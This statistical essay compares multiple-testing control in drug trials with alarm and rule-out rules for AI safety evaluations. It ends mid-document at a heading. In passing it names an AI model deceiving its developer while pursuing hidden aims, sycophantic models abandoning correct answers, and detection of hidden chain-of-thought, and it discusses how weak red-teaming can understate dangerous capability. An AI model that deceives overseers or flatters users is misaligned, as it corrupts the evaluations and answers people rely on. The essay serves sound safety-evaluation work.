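# Controlling error when many tests inform one decision: endpoint hierarchies in drug trials and alarm rules for AI safety evaluations

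## Why many tests make one decision less reliable

Multiplicity, or the multiple testing problem, is the increase in the chance of a false conclusion when one study runs many statistical tests and a positive result on any of them would count. Each test has a small chance of error, and these chances accumulate. Drug regulators have written detailed rules about this because a clinical trial usually measures several outcomes, called endpoints (such as deaths, hospital stays, pain and the ability to walk), and the company running it would like to claim success on whichever comes out well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), covers the problem at length. Developers of advanced AI systems face the same problem when they run hundreds of tests on a new model before deciding whether to release it.

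### A single test

A statistical test measures the evidence against a statement called the null hypothesis. In a drug trial this is usually "the drug has no effect on this endpoint". Suppose 100 patients take a drug for one month and a placebo for another, in random order, and then report which month was better. If the drug does nothing, each answer is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. If 61 patients prefer the drug month, the p-value is the probability of 61 or more heads in 100 tosses, which is 1.8%. If 60 prefer it, the p-value is 2.8%.

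Whether 1.8% is low enough depends on alpha, the permitted probability of a type I error, which means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Trials mostly set alpha at 0.05 for a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, and at 0.025 for a one-sided test, which checks only for benefit. A two-sided test normally gives half its alpha to each direction, so under both conventions the chance of declaring a useless drug beneficial is about 1 in 40. In the example, rejecting the null hypothesis at that level requires at least 61 patients.

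Missing a real effect is a type II error. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when it exists. If 65% of all patients would do better on the drug, the 100-patient trial has a power of about 83%. In the other 17% of such trials, the count falls below 61 by chance. More patients raise the power, and a stricter alpha lowers it. A null hypothesis that a trial fails to reject may therefore still be false because, as the FDA points out, the trial may have been too small.

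### Many tests at once

A test of a true null hypothesis gives a false positive with probability alpha, and correctly stays negative with probability 1 − alpha. If two tests are independent, the probability that both stay negative is (1 − alpha) × (1 − alpha). For m independent tests it is (1 − alpha)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − alpha)^m

With two endpoints each tested at one-sided 0.025, the chance of a false claim nearly doubles to about 5%, because the chance of avoiding one is 0.975 × 0.975, or about 0.95. The FDA puts the chance of a false claim at about 7% for three endpoints and 22% for ten. The EMEA, then the EU's drug regulator, gives 12% for five tests in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002). The chance grows faster at 0.05 per test, reaching 23% with five tests (Li, Taljaard and colleagues, *An introduction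 to multiplicity issues in clinical trials*, 2016).

| Independent tests, each at one-sided 0.025 | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.075 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.125 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 72% | 1.25 |
| 200 | 99.4% | 5 |

Endpoints in one trial come from the same patients and are often positively correlated, which can reduce the inflation. At the extreme, 200 copies of one test amount to one test, and the chance of a false positive stays at 2.5%.

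### A release decision that rests on 200 tasks

An evaluation task is one scored test of an AI system. It often consists of many items, each a single question or problem, and the score may be the share of items the model gets right. A different sample of items would have produced a somewhat different score. For this reason, the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to report results with a measure of uncertainty. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on methods of AI testing.

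A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require more safeguards. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies state most of these thresholds in words, so somebody has to decide what score on a particular task counts as reaching one.

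A developer might base its decision to release a model on 200 tasks, 50 in each of four risk areas: biology, cyber, automated AI research and misaligned behaviour. According to METR, company policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some policies also cover misalignment, for instance a model that deceives its developer while secretly pursuing conflicting aims. Each task has a danger line, the score that stands for the capability threshold. For a 100-item task with the line at half the items, the arithmetic is the same as in the drug trial. The null hypothesis is "the model's true success rate is no higher than half", and 61 successes are enough to reject it and flag the task.

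If a model sits exactly on the danger line in all 200 tasks and each task is tested at one-sided 0.025, five tasks will be falsely flagged on average. The chance of at least one false flag is 99.4% across all tasks and 72% within any single risk area. A rule that blocks release on any flag would block this model almost every time, even though it doesn't exceed the line on any task.

These figures describe a worst case, in which the model sits exactly on the danger line in every task. A drug with no effect has an effect of exactly zero, but a model can be far below the danger line, where a false flag is very unlikely. If the model sits on the line in 20 tasks and far below it in the other 180, the chance of at least one false flag is about 40%. Because scores are whole numbers, the 61-out-of-100 rule also has a true error rate of only 1.8%, which lowers the 99.4% to 97%. Treating the tasks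 as independent is a fair first approximation if each has its own items, because chance variation in one task's score doesn't affect the others. The approximation fails when a shared factor, such as a biased automated grader or a faulty server setting, pushes scores on many tasks in the same direction.

So far, a positive result has meant a flag. If a developer instead wants positive evidence of safety, the null hypothesis is reversed and the two types of error swap. In the first case, an alarm is the conclusion that a system may be above the danger threshold on at least one dimension. In the second, a rule-out claim is the conclusion that it is below the threshold on every dimension tested.

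| Purpose of the test | Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a drug works | The drug has no effect | A useless drug passes | An effective drug fails |
| Raise an alarm | The model is not above the danger threshold | A false alarm | A dangerous model goes unnoticed |
| Support a rule-out claim | The model is above the danger threshold | A dangerous model gets clearance | A safe model fails to get clearance |

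Alpha limits only the type I error rate. In a test meant to raise an alarm, a type II error is more serious. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much a model helps people do harm, therefore recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

### Which error rate to control

A family is a set of tests for which an evaluator controls a joint error rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one type I error in the family. The percentages in the first table are the family-wise error rates of uncorrected tests. Correction methods lower the rate to alpha, usually by requiring a smaller p-value from each test.

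The choice of family matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose the developer treats each risk area as its own family and limits the chance of a false flag in each to 2.5%. Across four independent areas, the chance of at least one false flag is still almost 10%. If a flag in any area can block the release, all 200 tasks inform one decision, so they belong in one family.

Control of the family-wise error rate can be weak or strong. Weak control keeps the rate at or below alpha when every null hypothesis in the family is true, but guarantees nothing if any of them is false. Strong control keeps it at or below alpha no matter which null hypotheses are true.

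A two-step procedure for a trial with ten endpoints can control the family-wise error rate when the drug does nothing, yet fail to control it when the drug affects one endpoint. The statistician first runs one overall test, at the 0.025 level, of whether the drug has any effect. If that test rejects, the statistician tests each endpoint at 0.025 without correction. For a drug that does nothing, the overall test stops the procedure 97.5% of the time, so the family-wise error rate cannot exceed 2.5%. But suppose the drug relieves pain strongly and has no effect on the other nine endpoints. The overall test then almost always rejects, correctly, and the statistician tests nine true null hypotheses without correction. The chance of at least one false claim among those nine is 20%.

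Regulators care about this case because many drugs work on some endpoints and fail on others, and a drug's label can make a separate claim for each. The FDA wants to limit the chance of a false favourable conclusion "regardless of which and how many" endpoints the drug has no true effect on. The EMEA likewise defines control of the type I error as strong control. According to *Graphical approaches for the control of generalized error rates* (2020), regulatory guidelines call for strong control in confirmatory trials, which are meant to settle a question for a final decision such as a licence.

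Weak control is sometimes enough. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) considers researchers who analyse one loosely stated hypothesis in many ways and report only the smallest p-value. If some of the analyses reflect a real effect, a false positive in another does little harm, because they all test the same broad idea. Similarly, if an alarm's only consequence is a delayed release and the model really is dangerous in cyber, a false flag in biology doesn't affect the delay. The false flag does matter if flags also determine which safeguards the developer builds, and the developer then needs strong control.

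A more lenient standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all results declared positive. Holding it at 5% allows, on average, about one false finding in every 20 positives.

### Fixing the plan before the results

A correction for multiple tests has to count every test that was run, including those left out of the report. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tasks on a model that is exactly at the danger threshold on all of them, then reports the ten most alarming scores without mentioning the other 20. An alpha of 0.0025 per test would keep the family-wise error rate at 2.5% if only ten tasks had been run. But the ten reported scores always include the most extreme of the 30, so the true rate is 1 − 0.9975^30, or about 7%. Checking the reported calculation would not reveal the mistake.

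The EMEA attributes the problem to the opportunity to choose the most favourable of several results, and says that multiplicity does not affect the error rate where no such choice exists. The choice can be among subsets of patients, times of measurement or statistical techniques. It can also be among corrections, because several valid methods may give different results on the same data, so the EMEA wants the preferred method named beforehand. The FDA asks companies to list every planned endpoint and analysis first, choose an adjustment to match, and not change the plan once they know which patients received which treatment. Changing a key feature after that can damage a trial's credibility so much that the company has to run another.

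Medical trials have often been less strict than these rules. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 39 confirmatory trials with several treatment groups, published in four leading medical journals in 2012. Only 46% adjusted for multiplicity.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as best practice in AI testing. Evaluators document, review and approve their experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work with the model. AI evaluation also has a form of selection that drug trials mostly lack. To bring out a model's full ability, evaluators try many prompts and settings and keep the ones that score best. If they do this on the same items that produce the final score, the score comes out too high because they are again choosing the most favourable result. The Network counts this among the most common and consequential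 mistakes in such work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final test.

Researchers can preregister how they will control error even when they don't know how many tests there will be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) looks for new types of unwanted behaviour in a sample of model outputs, and the number of types is unknown at the start. The researchers preregistered an upper limit on that number and a family-wise error budget of 0.05, which they divided by the limit. If the number of types is within the limit, and the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times in the sample, the chance of missing one or more types above a calculated frequency is at most 5%.

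*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) corrects a family of eight comparisons at a family-wise error rate of 0.05, and seven remain significant. However, the paper discloses that the eight were chosen after the results were available. Readers cannot tell how many other comparisons might have been included, so they cannot determine the true error rate.

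## Whether every test must pass or any one is enough

A plan for many tests has to start with the claim they are meant to support, because the claim determines which error accumulates. The FDA illustrates this with two kinds of drug trial. A treatment for burn wounds might make them close faster or reduce scarring. Either effect alone would matter to patients, so a trial can measure both and succeed if the drug improves at least one. Migraine causes nausea or sensitivity to light or sound as well as pain, and patients differ in which of these other symptoms bothers them most. In one design that the FDA describes, a migraine drug counts as effective only if it increases both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom.

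In the burn trial, passing either test is enough, so a useless drug has two chances to succeed by luck. The migraine trial requires both tests to pass, which means an effective drug can fail through bad luck on either one. Software companies face the same choice of rule when they test a change on some of their users. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, argue that a correction for multiple tests is usually wrong unless it matches the rule that turns the results into a decision.

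### When any one result is enough

The burn trial uses a union-intersection test. The overall null hypothesis is the intersection of the individual null hypotheses, so it is true only if the drug affects neither closure nor scarring. The test rejects it on the union of the individual rejections, meaning when at least one individual null hypothesis is rejected.

Without a correction, the chance of a false success therefore grows with each added endpoint. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides alpha by the number of tests. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Power needs no such adjustment. If the drug has the planned effect on an endpoint whose test has 80% power at the stricter alpha, the whole trial has at least 80% power.

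### When every test must pass

The migraine trial uses the reverse, an intersection-union test. Its overall null hypothesis is a union, "the drug fails on at least one endpoint", and the trial succeeds only if every test rejects its own null hypothesis. *Familial inference* (2022) credits union-intersection tests to a 1953 paper by Roy and intersection-union tests to a 1982 paper by Roger Berger.

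An earlier version of Berger's paper, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), uses an example from quality control. A buyer is considering upholstery fabric, for which an industry specification set nine standards covering strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests the fabric against each standard at level alpha, with the null hypothesis that the fabric does not meet it, and accepts the fabric only if all nine tests reject their null hypotheses. Berger calls accepting bad fabric (a type I error) the consumer's risk and turning away good fabric (a type II error) the producer's risk.

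The proof that this rule controls the type I error takes a few lines. Suppose the overall null hypothesis is true. Then the fabric falls short of at least one standard, say standard i. The buyer accepts only if all tests reject, and test i is one of them. Therefore:

P(all tests reject) ≤ P(test i rejects) ≤ alpha

The first step holds because several things can't happen together more often than any one of them happens. The second holds because the null hypothesis of test i is true and test i runs at level alpha. The proof doesn't use the number of tests or any assumption about how they are correlated. This is useful for the nine fabric measurements, since some are counts and others are continuous, and Berger thought a realistic joint model for them would be very difficult to write down.

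In drug trials, primary endpoints that must all succeed are called co-primary endpoints. Each is tested at the full alpha. The FDA's examples include migraine drugs and combination vaccines. A combination vaccine usually has to succeed against each pathogen it is meant to protect against.

### Whether alpha can be relaxed

If a migraine drug does nothing and the two tests are independent, its probability of passing both is only 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.0006. Because this can look too strict, some people have suggested testing each co-primary endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 instead of 0.05 to regain power. The FDA rejects the higher thresholds because they would weaken the evidence on each endpoint, and every endpoint is essential.

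Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) objected in *Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”*. They calculated that with two independent tests, an alpha of 0.158 on each (the square root of 0.025) would bring the chance of approving a useless drug back to 0.025, with much more power than before.

The calculation is right for a drug that has no effect on either endpoint. But if a drug reliably relieves pain and does nothing for the other symptom, the pain test almost always rejects, so the chance of approval is roughly the chance that the other test makes an error, which is now 15.8%. The relaxed rule therefore gives only weak control. Berger showed that the type I error is highest when a product just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. The error then reaches alpha, so relaxing the tests would push it above alpha. Niehaus and colleagues concede the FDA's point if the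 aim is assurance on each endpoint. Their proposal suits a regulator who is concerned only about approving drugs with no benefit at all. For AI systems, the lopsided case is the realistic one, since a model can be far below the danger threshold in biology and right at it in cyber.

### The price of requiring all to pass

Requiring success on every co-primary endpoint reduces power. If two independent endpoints each have 80% power, a drug that works on both succeeds on both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The FDA suggests powering each at about 90%, which raises the chance of succeeding on both to 81%, and advises careful thought before using more than two. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that with ten independent tests at 80% power, the chance that all of them succeed is below 11%.

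They solve this by correcting power instead of alpha. They divide the permitted type II error by the number of tests, so for a joint power of 80%, each of ten tests needs 98% power. This is sufficient however the tests are correlated.

Requiring every test to pass becomes very demanding when there are hundreds of tests. A safe system that passes each of 200 independent tests with probability 0.99 passes all of them only 13% of the time (0.99^200). To pass all of them with probability 0.9, it can fail each test only about 1 time in 2,000, rather than 1 in 100.

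In the earlier example of 100-item tasks with the danger line at half the items, an evaluator needs a score of 39 or less to show at one-sided 0.025 that a model is below the line, just as a score of 61 or more raises a flag. A model with a true success rate of just under 29% on every task passes each one with probability 0.99, but usually fails at least one of the 200. To pass all 200 at least nine times in ten, a model would need a true rate of around 24%.

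The alternative is to use more items per task, which recovers the lost power. A model with a true rate of 35% passes one 100-item task 83% of the time but practically never passes all 200 such tasks. If each task has about 300 items, the same model passes all 200 about nine times in ten.

Some decisions combine the two forms. Schultzberg and colleagues describe a rule for releasing product changes at Spotify, where they work. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, must improve, and every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, must pass a test showing that it hasn't fallen by more than a set amount. With five metrics of each type, an alpha of 0.05 and a permitted type II error of 0.2, each success metric gets an alpha of 0.01 and each guardrail gets the full 0.05. Every test needs about 97% power because the permitted type II error is divided among six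 requirements, which are the five guardrails and the one success condition.

Spotify's full rule also includes tests that block a release if any metric shows a significant decline. These tests apply even to guardrail metrics, which already have to pass. Each test works like an alarm and adds another chance of blocking a good change. Their combined false alarm rate therefore has to be smaller than the type II error the company allows for the whole decision.

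### Alarms and rule-out claims

If the null hypothesis is that an AI system is safe, rejecting it on any one test is enough to raise an alarm. Ruling out danger requires every test to reject the null hypothesis that the system is dangerous.

| Claim | Overall null hypothesis | More costly error | Does alpha need correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The model is not above the danger threshold on any dimension | Type II: a dangerous model goes unnoticed | Yes, to limit false alarms |
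| Rule-out claim | The model is above the danger threshold on at least one dimension | Type I: a dangerous model gets clearance | No |

For a rule-out claim, alpha limits the more serious error, clearing a dangerous model, and the evaluator needs no correction to limit it. The loss of power affects the developer, whose safe model may not be cleared. For an alarm, correction limits the less serious error, a false alarm, but makes missing a real danger more likely because a stricter alpha lowers power.

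The choice of null hypothesis also determines who must prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts two positions. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do. If only an alarm can stop a release, a developer benefits from testing on few items, because a small test seldom raises an alarm. A small test works against the developer if release requires a rule-out claim.

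The "all" form is right when danger on any one dimension is enough for serious harm. Tasks within a dimension may be related differently. Suppose that making a certain weapon takes five steps, and that a user can't complete any of them without the model's help. A model that is below the line on even one step is then not dangerous, so rejecting any one of the five null hypotheses would support clearance. But this gives a dangerous model five chances to be cleared by luck, so the evaluator has to correct alpha after all.

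### Why the absence of an alarm is not evidence of safety

Suppose a model's true success rate on a 100-item task is 55%, which is above the danger line. If an alarm requires 61 successes, the model will fall short about 87% of the time. On a 20-item task where an alarm requires 15 successes, it will fall short about 94% of the time. Weaker tests miss the danger more often, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a model is safe. Wellek and Blettner warn of the same mistake in medicine in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*, where they explain that a negative result in an ordinary two-sided test doesn't prove that two treatments are equivalent.

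An upper confidence bound provides the missing evidence. It is the highest true rate reasonably compatible with the result. For a one-sided 97.5% bound, it is the true rate at which a score at or below the observed one would have a 2.5% probability. If the bound is below the danger line, the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis of danger at the 0.025 level.

A score of 39 out of 100 has an upper bound of 49%, which is just low enough for a rule-out. A score of 45 is also below the danger line, but its upper bound is 55%, so the model may well be above the line. In this example, every score from 40 to 60 leads to neither an alarm nor a rule-out.

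Drug regulators use the same method. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, formerly the EMEA) describes it in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). To show that a drug does not unacceptably raise the risk of a side effect, a company must first state the largest acceptable increase, called the margin. The whole confidence interval must then lie on the safe side of that margin. When there are several comparisons, the "all" form applies. In the trial design described in *Improved Efficiency for Cross-Arm Comparisons via Platform Designs* (2021), the claim succeeds only if the upper bound for each comparison is below its own margin, and alpha is not corrected.

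The margin matters just as much in studies of how far AI helps people do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, found that AI help made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks. Such a finding alone doesn't show how large a benefit the trial could rule out. If five people succeeded in each group of 75 in a hypothetical trial, the estimated effect would be zero. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates would run from about 0.3 to 3.3, so AI help might still triple the success rate.

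*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore asks researchers to follow up a non-significant result with a test against bounds they set in advance, and gives a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. The imaginary trial would rule out a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so anyone allowed to choose the margin after seeing the results could choose the conclusion. The EMA strongly discourages changing a margin after the fact. It also says that if no trial of feasible size can exclude a relevant difference, a company should admit this rather than pick a margin it can meet.

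### When the best possible result is zero

Some safety tests count harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what a count of zero shows about the rate of harmful responses. If a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, the chance that 299 independent prompts produce no harmful response is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. No harmful responses to 299 prompts therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 1%, at an alpha of 0.05. The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the rate, so supporting a claim of less than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful responses, and less than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

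Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the feasible maximum in the main example, while AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520. A benchmark of that size is adequate for common harms, but Kaur concludes that the case for safety must rest on other kinds of evidence when harms are rare and catastrophic.

The method of calculating the bound also matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an AI system when an upper bound on its failure probability is below a set threshold, and derives the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for averages of independent results. The paper acknowledges that this bound is very conservative and may force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. With 299 prompts and no failures, the Hoeffding bound at an alpha of 0.05 is about 7%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 15,000 prompts without a failure. The exact calculation,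 which works for independent items with a yes-or-no result, gives 1% with 299 prompts.

### What a confidence bound leaves out

A confidence bound accounts only for chance in the sample of items, not for an evaluator's failure to bring out what the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in testing is typically only a lower limit on the worst that a model could do. It says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each been unable to rule out some dangerous capabilities in their own models.

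Drug trials have a similar weakness. The EMA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. Sloppy methods make two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false success more likely in a trial meant to show that a drug is no worse than another, but not in one meant to show that it is better. In the same way, poor prompting lowers a model's scores, which cannot add to false alarms but can push the error rate of a rule-out claim far above alpha.

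The EMA's best safeguard is a third group of patients on placebo, which shows whether the trial can detect the effect of a drug known to work. An AI evaluator could run the same evaluation on a model already known to be above the danger line and check that it scores above the line.

Such a check matters most where the evidence consists of failed attempts. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that conclusion depends mostly on the model's failure to help well enough in red-teaming, exercises in which people try to get dangerous assistance from it.

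Kaur shows that how strongly a failed attempt suggests that a model is safe depends on how likely the exercise is to succeed with a dangerous model and with a safe one. If the exercise would succeed 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% with a safe one, a failure is nine times as likely with the safe model. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failure is only one and a half times as likely with the safe model. The rate for dangerous models is 90% in both, so an evaluator who reports only that rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

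## Sorting tests into primary, secondary and exploratory

The "any" and "all" rules treat every test in a family as equally important. But a trial measures a few outcomes used to decide whether the drug works, some that would be worth adding to its label, and often many more that merely interest the researchers. The FDA calls these three levels primary, secondary and exploratory.

### What each level can support

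Primary endpoints determine whether a trial meets its objective. If only one of a trial's 30 endpoints is primary, the trial can succeed only on that one, so its test needs no correction for the other 29.

Secondary endpoints support further claims. Some extend the main finding, as when a heart drug that reduces hospital stays also improves survival. Others concern a separate benefit, such as less disability in a multiple sclerosis trial whose primary endpoint is the relapse rate. A company can formally test secondary endpoints only after the primary endpoints have shown an effect, and it must control the overall type I error rate across both levels together. If a company could claim success on secondary endpoints after the primary one failed, they would in effect be extra primary endpoints. The FDA also suggests keeping the list short, because in a long list each endpoint has to meet a stricter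 threshold or comes so late in the testing order that it may never be tested.

All other endpoints are exploratory. They need no correction because nobody draws a conclusion from them. A chance success among them does little harm if it only suggests an idea for the next trial, but the exemption ends once someone offers the result as evidence. The FDA takes a similar view of descriptive analyses. A label may describe how quickly a proven effect begins, without a p-value, but it may not present a finding from outside the testing plan as if it were certain.

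An AI evaluation could use the same levels:

| Level | What a positive result supports | Drug trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The main claim | Relapse rate in multiple sclerosis | Whether novices with AI help complete realistic laboratory work |
| Secondary | A further claim, once the main one stands | Disability | Automated questions about laboratory troubleshooting |
| Exploratory | No claim, only ideas for later studies | A new blood marker | Which kinds of prompt the novices found useful |

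The realistic study is primary because it comes closest to the harm that the developer wants to rule out. It is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can run hundreds of automated proxy tasks cheaply. The proxy tasks can support narrower claims, such as that the model troubleshoots no better than a textbook. But if the realistic study doesn't support ruling out the harm, good results on the proxy tasks can't make up for that.

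Alarms need different treatment because making a task secondary means giving up a possible warning, rather than a possible claim about a drug. If the realistic study finds nothing but an automated task shows the model carrying out a cyberattack on its own, it would be absurd to ignore the attack because the task was secondary. Any task that can stop a release by itself is primary for the alarm, even if it is listed as secondary in the plan.

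### Why death is sometimes a secondary endpoint

The most important outcome may be too rare to test as the primary endpoint. A trial needs about 6,700 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 5% to 4% with 80% power at a two-sided alpha of 0.05. It needs about 390 in each group to detect the same proportional fall in a common event, from 50% to 40%.

The FDA therefore accepts a more frequent or earlier outcome as primary if it is clinically important, with the rarer or later one as secondary. Some cancer trials use the time until the disease progresses or the patient dies as the primary endpoint and overall survival as a secondary one. Progression happens sooner than death, and the drug's effect on it is often larger because treatments patients receive after progression can obscure the difference in survival.

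Realistic AI studies face the same difficulty. If 5% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure without AI, detecting a doubling to 10% takes about 430 people in each group. The randomised trial of AI help in biology had 153 participants in total. Researchers could instead make the number of completed steps primary and completion of the whole procedure secondary. This works only if the more frequent outcome matters in itself. Slower tumour growth matters to a patient, and partial progress towards a weapon arguably matters too. A study that makes a quiz score its primary endpoint for convenience can support only a claim about quiz performance, because the score doesn't matter in itself.

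### Combining several outcomes into one

Another way to deal with rare events is a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as soon as any one of several events occurs. Heart trials often combine heart attack, stroke and death, and measure the time to whichever comes first. The combined event is more common than any of its parts, so the trial can be smaller. The composite also needs only one test, which avoids a correction for multiple testing.

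A multi-component endpoint combines several measurements of each patient into one rating. In trials of islet-cell transplants for type 1 diabetes, a patient counts as a responder only if a marker of long-term blood sugar is normal and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar have stopped. A scoring system for rheumatoid arthritis requires improvement in two specific features and in at least three of five others.

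Co-primary endpoints also require success on several outcomes, but across the group rather than within each patient. Suppose a migraine drug frees 40% of patients from pain and 40% from their most bothersome other symptom. The share who respond on both is 40% if these are the same patients, but only 16% if the two effects are independent. A multi-component endpoint therefore loses power when a drug helps different patients in different ways.

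### How the least serious event can carry a composite

The RENAAL trial, described by Brenner, Cooper and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of Losartan on renal and cardiovascular outcomes*, compared the blood pressure drug losartan with placebo in 1,513 patients who had type 2 diabetes and kidney disease. Its primary endpoint was a composite of three events:

- a doubling of serum creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail
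- end-stage renal disease, meaning that the patient needs dialysis or a transplant
- death

Over an average of 3.4 years, 327 patients on losartan and 359 on placebo had at least one of these events, a 16% reduction in risk (p = 0.02). Of the first events, 52% were doublings of creatinine, 19% were end-stage renal disease and 29% were deaths. The losartan label from the FDA (2025) gives the figures for each group:

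| Event | First event, losartan | First event, placebo | At any time, losartan | At any time, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine doubling | 21.6% | 26.0% | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| End-stage renal disease | 8.5% | 8.5% | 19.6% | 25.5% |
| Death | 13.4% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Any of the three | 43.5% | 47.1% | | |

The rate of the composite endpoint fell by 3.6 percentage points. Counting only each patient's first event, creatinine doublings fell by 4.4 points, end-stage renal disease was unchanged and deaths rose by 0.8 points. The entire gain therefore came from creatinine doubling, a laboratory measure and the least serious component.

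But the first-event columns also hide a benefit. A patient whose creatinine doubles and who later needs dialysis counts only once in the composite, at the doubling. Over the whole trial, losartan reduced end-stage renal disease from 25.5% to 19.6% (p = 0.002), while deaths hardly differed. The composite alone could not have shown either result. The drug's approved use, reprinted on PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Cozaar*, mentions creatinine doubling and end-stage renal disease but not death.

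RENAAL also had a secondary composite endpoint of cardiovascular illness and death, on which the groups did not differ significantly. Brenner and colleagues reported that losartan did reduce one component, first hospital stays for heart failure, by 32% (p = 0.005). Under the FDA's current guidance, a claim about a single component needs its own place in the testing plan and a correction for the extra test. The losartan label includes the negative result for the composite but omits the heart failure result.

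Sometimes most of the difference in a composite endpoint comes from one serious component. The LIFE trial compared losartan with atenolol, another blood pressure drug, in 9,193 patients, using a composite of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. Losartan patients had 80 fewer first events, and non-fatal strokes accounted for 77 of them. Heart attacks were slightly more common on losartan. The approved use is therefore to reduce the risk of stroke.

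The problem in RENAAL is common in other trials. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint*, a review of 63 cardiovascular trials, found that procedures to restore blood flow occurred more often and showed a larger treatment effect than the other common components, although these procedures matter least clinically. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* recommends asking whether the components occur about equally often and whether the treatment reduces them by similar proportions.

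*Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (Bellos, Marinaki and Benetou, 2026) compared effects on 38 composite outcomes from eight trials with the effect on kidney failure or cardiovascular death. In one trial, DAPA-CKD, the hazard ratio (the event rate on the drug relative to placebo) was 0.61 for the composite and 0.81 for cardiovascular death. The confidence interval for cardiovascular death ran from 0.58 to 1.12, so the trial did not show whether the drug prevented such deaths.

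How well a composite matched the serious outcome depended on the share of events that outcome supplied, but not clearly on the number of components. When the serious outcome supplied 50 to 75% of the events, most composites gave an estimate of the drug's effect similar to the estimate for the serious outcome alone. When it supplied less than 25%, composites understated the effect on the serious outcome more often than they overstated it. This pattern is tentative because there were only eight trials and the confidence intervals were wide, but it suggests that a composite with a rare serious component may mislead in either direction.

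### Benchmark indexes as composites

An index that averages many AI benchmarks has the same weakness. Suppose a model scores 20 in biology, 70 in cyber, 30 in automated research and 20 in misaligned behaviour, and the danger line is 50 in each area. The average is 35, which is below the line even though the cyber score is above it.

Pooling can also conceal an improvement. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give in when a user disagrees. Their "follow rate" combines cases where the model abandons a correct answer with cases where it accepts a correction. When they moved a formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question, Llama-3.1-8B's follow rate fell by only 5.1 points, but the harmful part, abandoning correct answers, fell from 54.7% to 42.8%.

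*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines six measurements into one score. The score tests whether a model given no instruction to reason step by step behaves more like one told to reason or like one told to answer directly. On school mathematics problems, several measurements contributed. On a set of yes-or-no questions, nearly all of the signal came from the trend in the model's uncertainty over the course of its answer. Removing that measurement lowered the score by 0.60, while removing any other changed it by at most 0.21. The only measurement that involved intervening in the model's internal states was undefined or zero in at least 94% of cases, so it hardly affected the result.

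Singh and colleagues recomputed a score leaving out one part at a time, which is an easy check for any index. A developer that needs a conclusion about one part should test that part separately.

### How the boundary of a family can change a verdict

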